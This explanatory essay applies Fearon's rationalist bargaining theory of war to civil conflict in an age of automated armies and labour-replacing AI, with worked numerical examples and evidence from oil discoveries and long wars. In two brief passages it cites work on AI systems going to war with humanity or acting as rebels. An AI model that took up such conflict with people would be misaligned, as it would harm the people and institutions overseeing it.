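War destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared. Suppose a government and an armed group dispute 1 unit of revenue a year. If both value each year's revenue 10% less than the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9), the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The group has a 40% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 1.

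The group can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting, and the government 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. These add up to only 8 of the 10 at stake, so both sides would do better with any deal that gives the group between 3 and 5. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) calls the failure to find such deals the central puzzle about war. The paper is about wars between states, but researchers have since applied its argument to civil wars.

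Greed and grievance alone do not explain why groups fight instead of reaching a deal, unless people want revenge or value fighting for its own sake. A greedy group could take a share of the revenue without fighting, and the government could offer an aggrieved group the rights or posts it demands. Leaders may also be irrational, or may gain from a war while other people bear the harm. Fearon sets these possibilities aside to ask why rational leaders would fight, and finds essentially two reasons: they may have private information about their own strength or determination, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a promise.

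### Hidden strength

If the group believes it has a 50% chance of winning, it will want a deal worth at least 4. If the government puts that chance at 20%, it will offer at most 3. No deal satisfies both, although one would if they agreed about the odds.

They cannot always settle the disagreement by talking, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength and may need to hide its plans. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to make real compromises. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but revealing the plan might have ruined it.

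AI could make such disagreements more common. A government that has just automated part of its army may not know how well the machines will work in war, and its opponents will know even less. If the government can read the rebels' messages, it will want to keep that secret so that they don't change how they communicate. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the difficulty of measuring what AI can do makes war more likely, though the paper is about war between people and AI systems.

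Better monitoring could also reduce uncertainty. In the example, if surveillance showed the government that the group really had a 40% chance, the government would be willing to offer up to 5, and the group would accept 4. But if the group were wrong instead, surveillance that only the government could see would not correct the group's mistake.

Private information explains how civil wars start better than it explains why they last. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and found that a quarter lasted at least 12 years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and tactics well, as they did in Sri Lanka, so something else must be stopping them from making peace.

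### Fighting before it is too late

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know that new AI will cut the group's chance of winning from 40% this year to 10% from next year onwards. Fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the group, so the government could offer nothing and the group would have to accept.

Fighting now is still worth 3 to the group. The government can credibly offer at most this year's whole unit of revenue, which is worth 1. A promise of 0.4 units every year, worth 4 in total, would suit both sides better than war, but the government would have no reason to keep it after the first year, so the group fights.

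If the group's chance stayed at 40%, it could still threaten a war worth 3 to it next year. That threat is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today, so the government could credibly offer a deal worth up to 3.7, and the group would not need to fight.

This calculation assumes that the government always offers as little as it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a more generous limit, under which the government might give up everything except what it could secure by fighting next year. The best credible offer is then 2.8, which is still not enough. But if the government lost somewhat more by fighting, the limit would rise above 3 and peace would be possible.

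The group in this example fears the peace it would have to accept, not a government attack next year. In the joining condition, L and G are unchanged, and the group fights now because it expects r, the harm from rebelling, to be much higher later.

How fast the group's chance of winning falls is crucial. The table shows what happens if it drops from 40% to 10% in equal steps over four years. Each year's payment is the smallest amount that would stop the group from fighting that year.

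| Year | Group's chance of winning | Value of fighting | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 onwards | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Every payment is less than the 1 unit available, so the government can keep the peace. But gradual change can prevent a war without protecting the people who are losing power. Here, the group receives most of the revenue for four years and then nothing.

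So far, AI and drones have changed the balance between governments and rebels over several years, and in Myanmar the advantage shifted in both directions. That makes a sudden, predictable loss of power less likely. Labour-replacing AI could change the balance faster if it let a government quickly build an army of machines. The government's opponents would then have a reason to act before the machines were ready. If AI were about to strengthen the rebels instead, the government would have a reason to attack early.

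### An advantage from striking first

AI could create a related problem if it gave a large advantage to whoever attacked first, for example because a first strike could disable the other side's machines. Suppose two commanders share power and each has an automated force. The prize is again worth 10, each would lose 1.5 by fighting, and whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning. Striking first is then worth 5.5 to either commander (70% of 10, minus 1.5). A stable deal would have to give each of them at least that much, or 11 in total, but there is only 10 to share.

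Fearon doubts that the problem is often this extreme. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever deal they made. A smaller advantage from attacking first would still leave fewer deals that both commanders prefer to fighting, so a disagreement about their strength would be more likely to end in war.

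### Promises made under threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use similar reasoning to explain why ruling elites have sometimes given poorer people the vote. In their theory, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a recession. The elite can respond by promising to redistribute wealth, but the poor know the elite may break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible because it gives them power over taxes in later years, when they may be unable to revolt.

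The problem can also lead to a coup against a democracy. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell describes a case where the poor hold power and the rich can stage a coup only when the economy is weak. The poor would like to buy them off with low taxes. But the rich expect the poor to raise taxes again when the economy recovers, so they seize power while they can.

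Labour-replacing AI could permanently remove the threat of revolt. Suppose a government promises to pay everyone a share of the income from AI. If the intelligence curse argument is right, the government would have little reason to keep paying once machines did most of the work and policing. Workers who foresaw this would have a reason to strike or revolt while they still could.

Voting rights might not solve the problem either, because a ruler whose soldiers were machines might be able to ignore an election. In countries with strong courts and an army that obeys the law, workers could more safely rely on promises written into law.

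There are good reasons to doubt that workers would start a war over this. The model treats a group as a single person, but each of millions of workers would prefer that someone else take the risk. They would also have to foresee how much power they were about to lose, and many might not believe it until too late. Overthrowing the government would give the winners control of the state's own machines, but it would not stop companies abroad from developing AI. Early strikes, protests and votes seem more likely than a rebellion. An ethnic group that already has leaders and weapons is much closer to the actor the model describes.

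### What oil discoveries suggest

New oilfields offer a rough test, because people can often see that a government will become richer years before the money arrives. Bell and Wolford (2015), in *Oil Discoveries, Shifting Power, and Civil Conflict*, use new discoveries to measure how much stronger the government expects to become. They argue that the prospect of oil revenue can lead to civil conflict, but only in poorer states, where it threatens to change the balance of power between the government and its opponents.

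*Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (Lei and Michaels, 2011) found that giant discoveries made internal armed conflict about 5 to 8 percentage points more likely. The increase was especially large in countries that had conflicts or coups in the previous decade. This result covers ongoing conflicts as well as new ones, so some of the effect may come from existing wars that lasted longer.

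Greed could explain it just as well, since people may also fight to seize a giant oilfield. Offshore discoveries would be a better test because rebels can rarely steal oil at sea. If conflict increased after an offshore discovery but before any oil was sold, fear of a stronger government would be a more likely explanation. Even then, some people might be fighting to control the government that would receive the oil revenue.

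### What long wars suggest

There is more evidence on how civil wars end. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter found that negotiations resolved 55% of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Negotiations to end civil wars always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the peace treaty and usually failed otherwise. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee treaties that were likely to work anyway, so the guarantees may not fully explain the success.

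Disarmament could explain much of the difference. Both sides keep their armies after a war between states, but rebels usually have to disband after a civil war. *Civil War Termination* (2013) explains that the government can then take back concessions it made to end the fighting. Rebels who expect this may decide to fight for complete victory.

Fearon's model begins with a government that a crisis has temporarily weakened. The government would like to offer a rebellious region some autonomy, but the rebels expect it to withdraw the offer once it recovers, so the war continues until one side wins. If each side has a 3% chance of winning in any year, the war will last about 17 years on average, even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal.

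Wars between an ethnic minority and state-backed settlers from the dominant group tend to last especially long, which fits the model. The government will remain under pressure to help the settlers, so its promises of autonomy are hard to believe. But Fearon developed the model to explain patterns he had already found, so they are not an independent test of it. He concedes that it would have been better to set aside a third or half of the wars to check the results.

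There is less evidence that expected shifts in power start civil wars. The high risk in newly independent states fits the theory, because a minority may expect a weak new government to become stronger. But those governments were also easier to fight while they were weak. Powell reports that the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. This is weak evidence about countries where the law barely restrains armed groups. Powell calls the importance of shifting power an open question.

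Shifts large enough to cause war may also be unusual. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare". AI could be an exception, but a group that saw its position weakening might slow its decline by buying equipment or finding a foreign sponsor.

Most work that applies the bargaining model to AI is about other kinds of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is about states that might attack each other before one of them develops advanced AI. Goldstein discusses civil wars, but with AI systems as the rebels.

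### How could a government make its promises credible?

One solution is to pay the group immediately. In the example, the government needs to offer something worth 3 but has only 1 unit available this year. If it could borrow 2 more from abroad, it could buy peace without asking the group to trust it. Powell notes that loans and foreign aid can ease the problem in this way. But the group would need to keep the money somewhere the government couldn't seize it.

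The government could also limit its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to avoid war. Similarly, a government could give the group joint control of its automated forces, so that neither could use them without the other. In the example, a deal is possible if the group's chance of winning never falls below about 32%. The government would benefit too, because it would give up 3 and keep 7 under peace, but would have only 5 after a war.

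The group would still have to check that the government was keeping to the limit. It could see whether soldiers had entered a demilitarised zone, but it might be unable to tell whether the government had secretly kept a second copy of the software that controls the machines.
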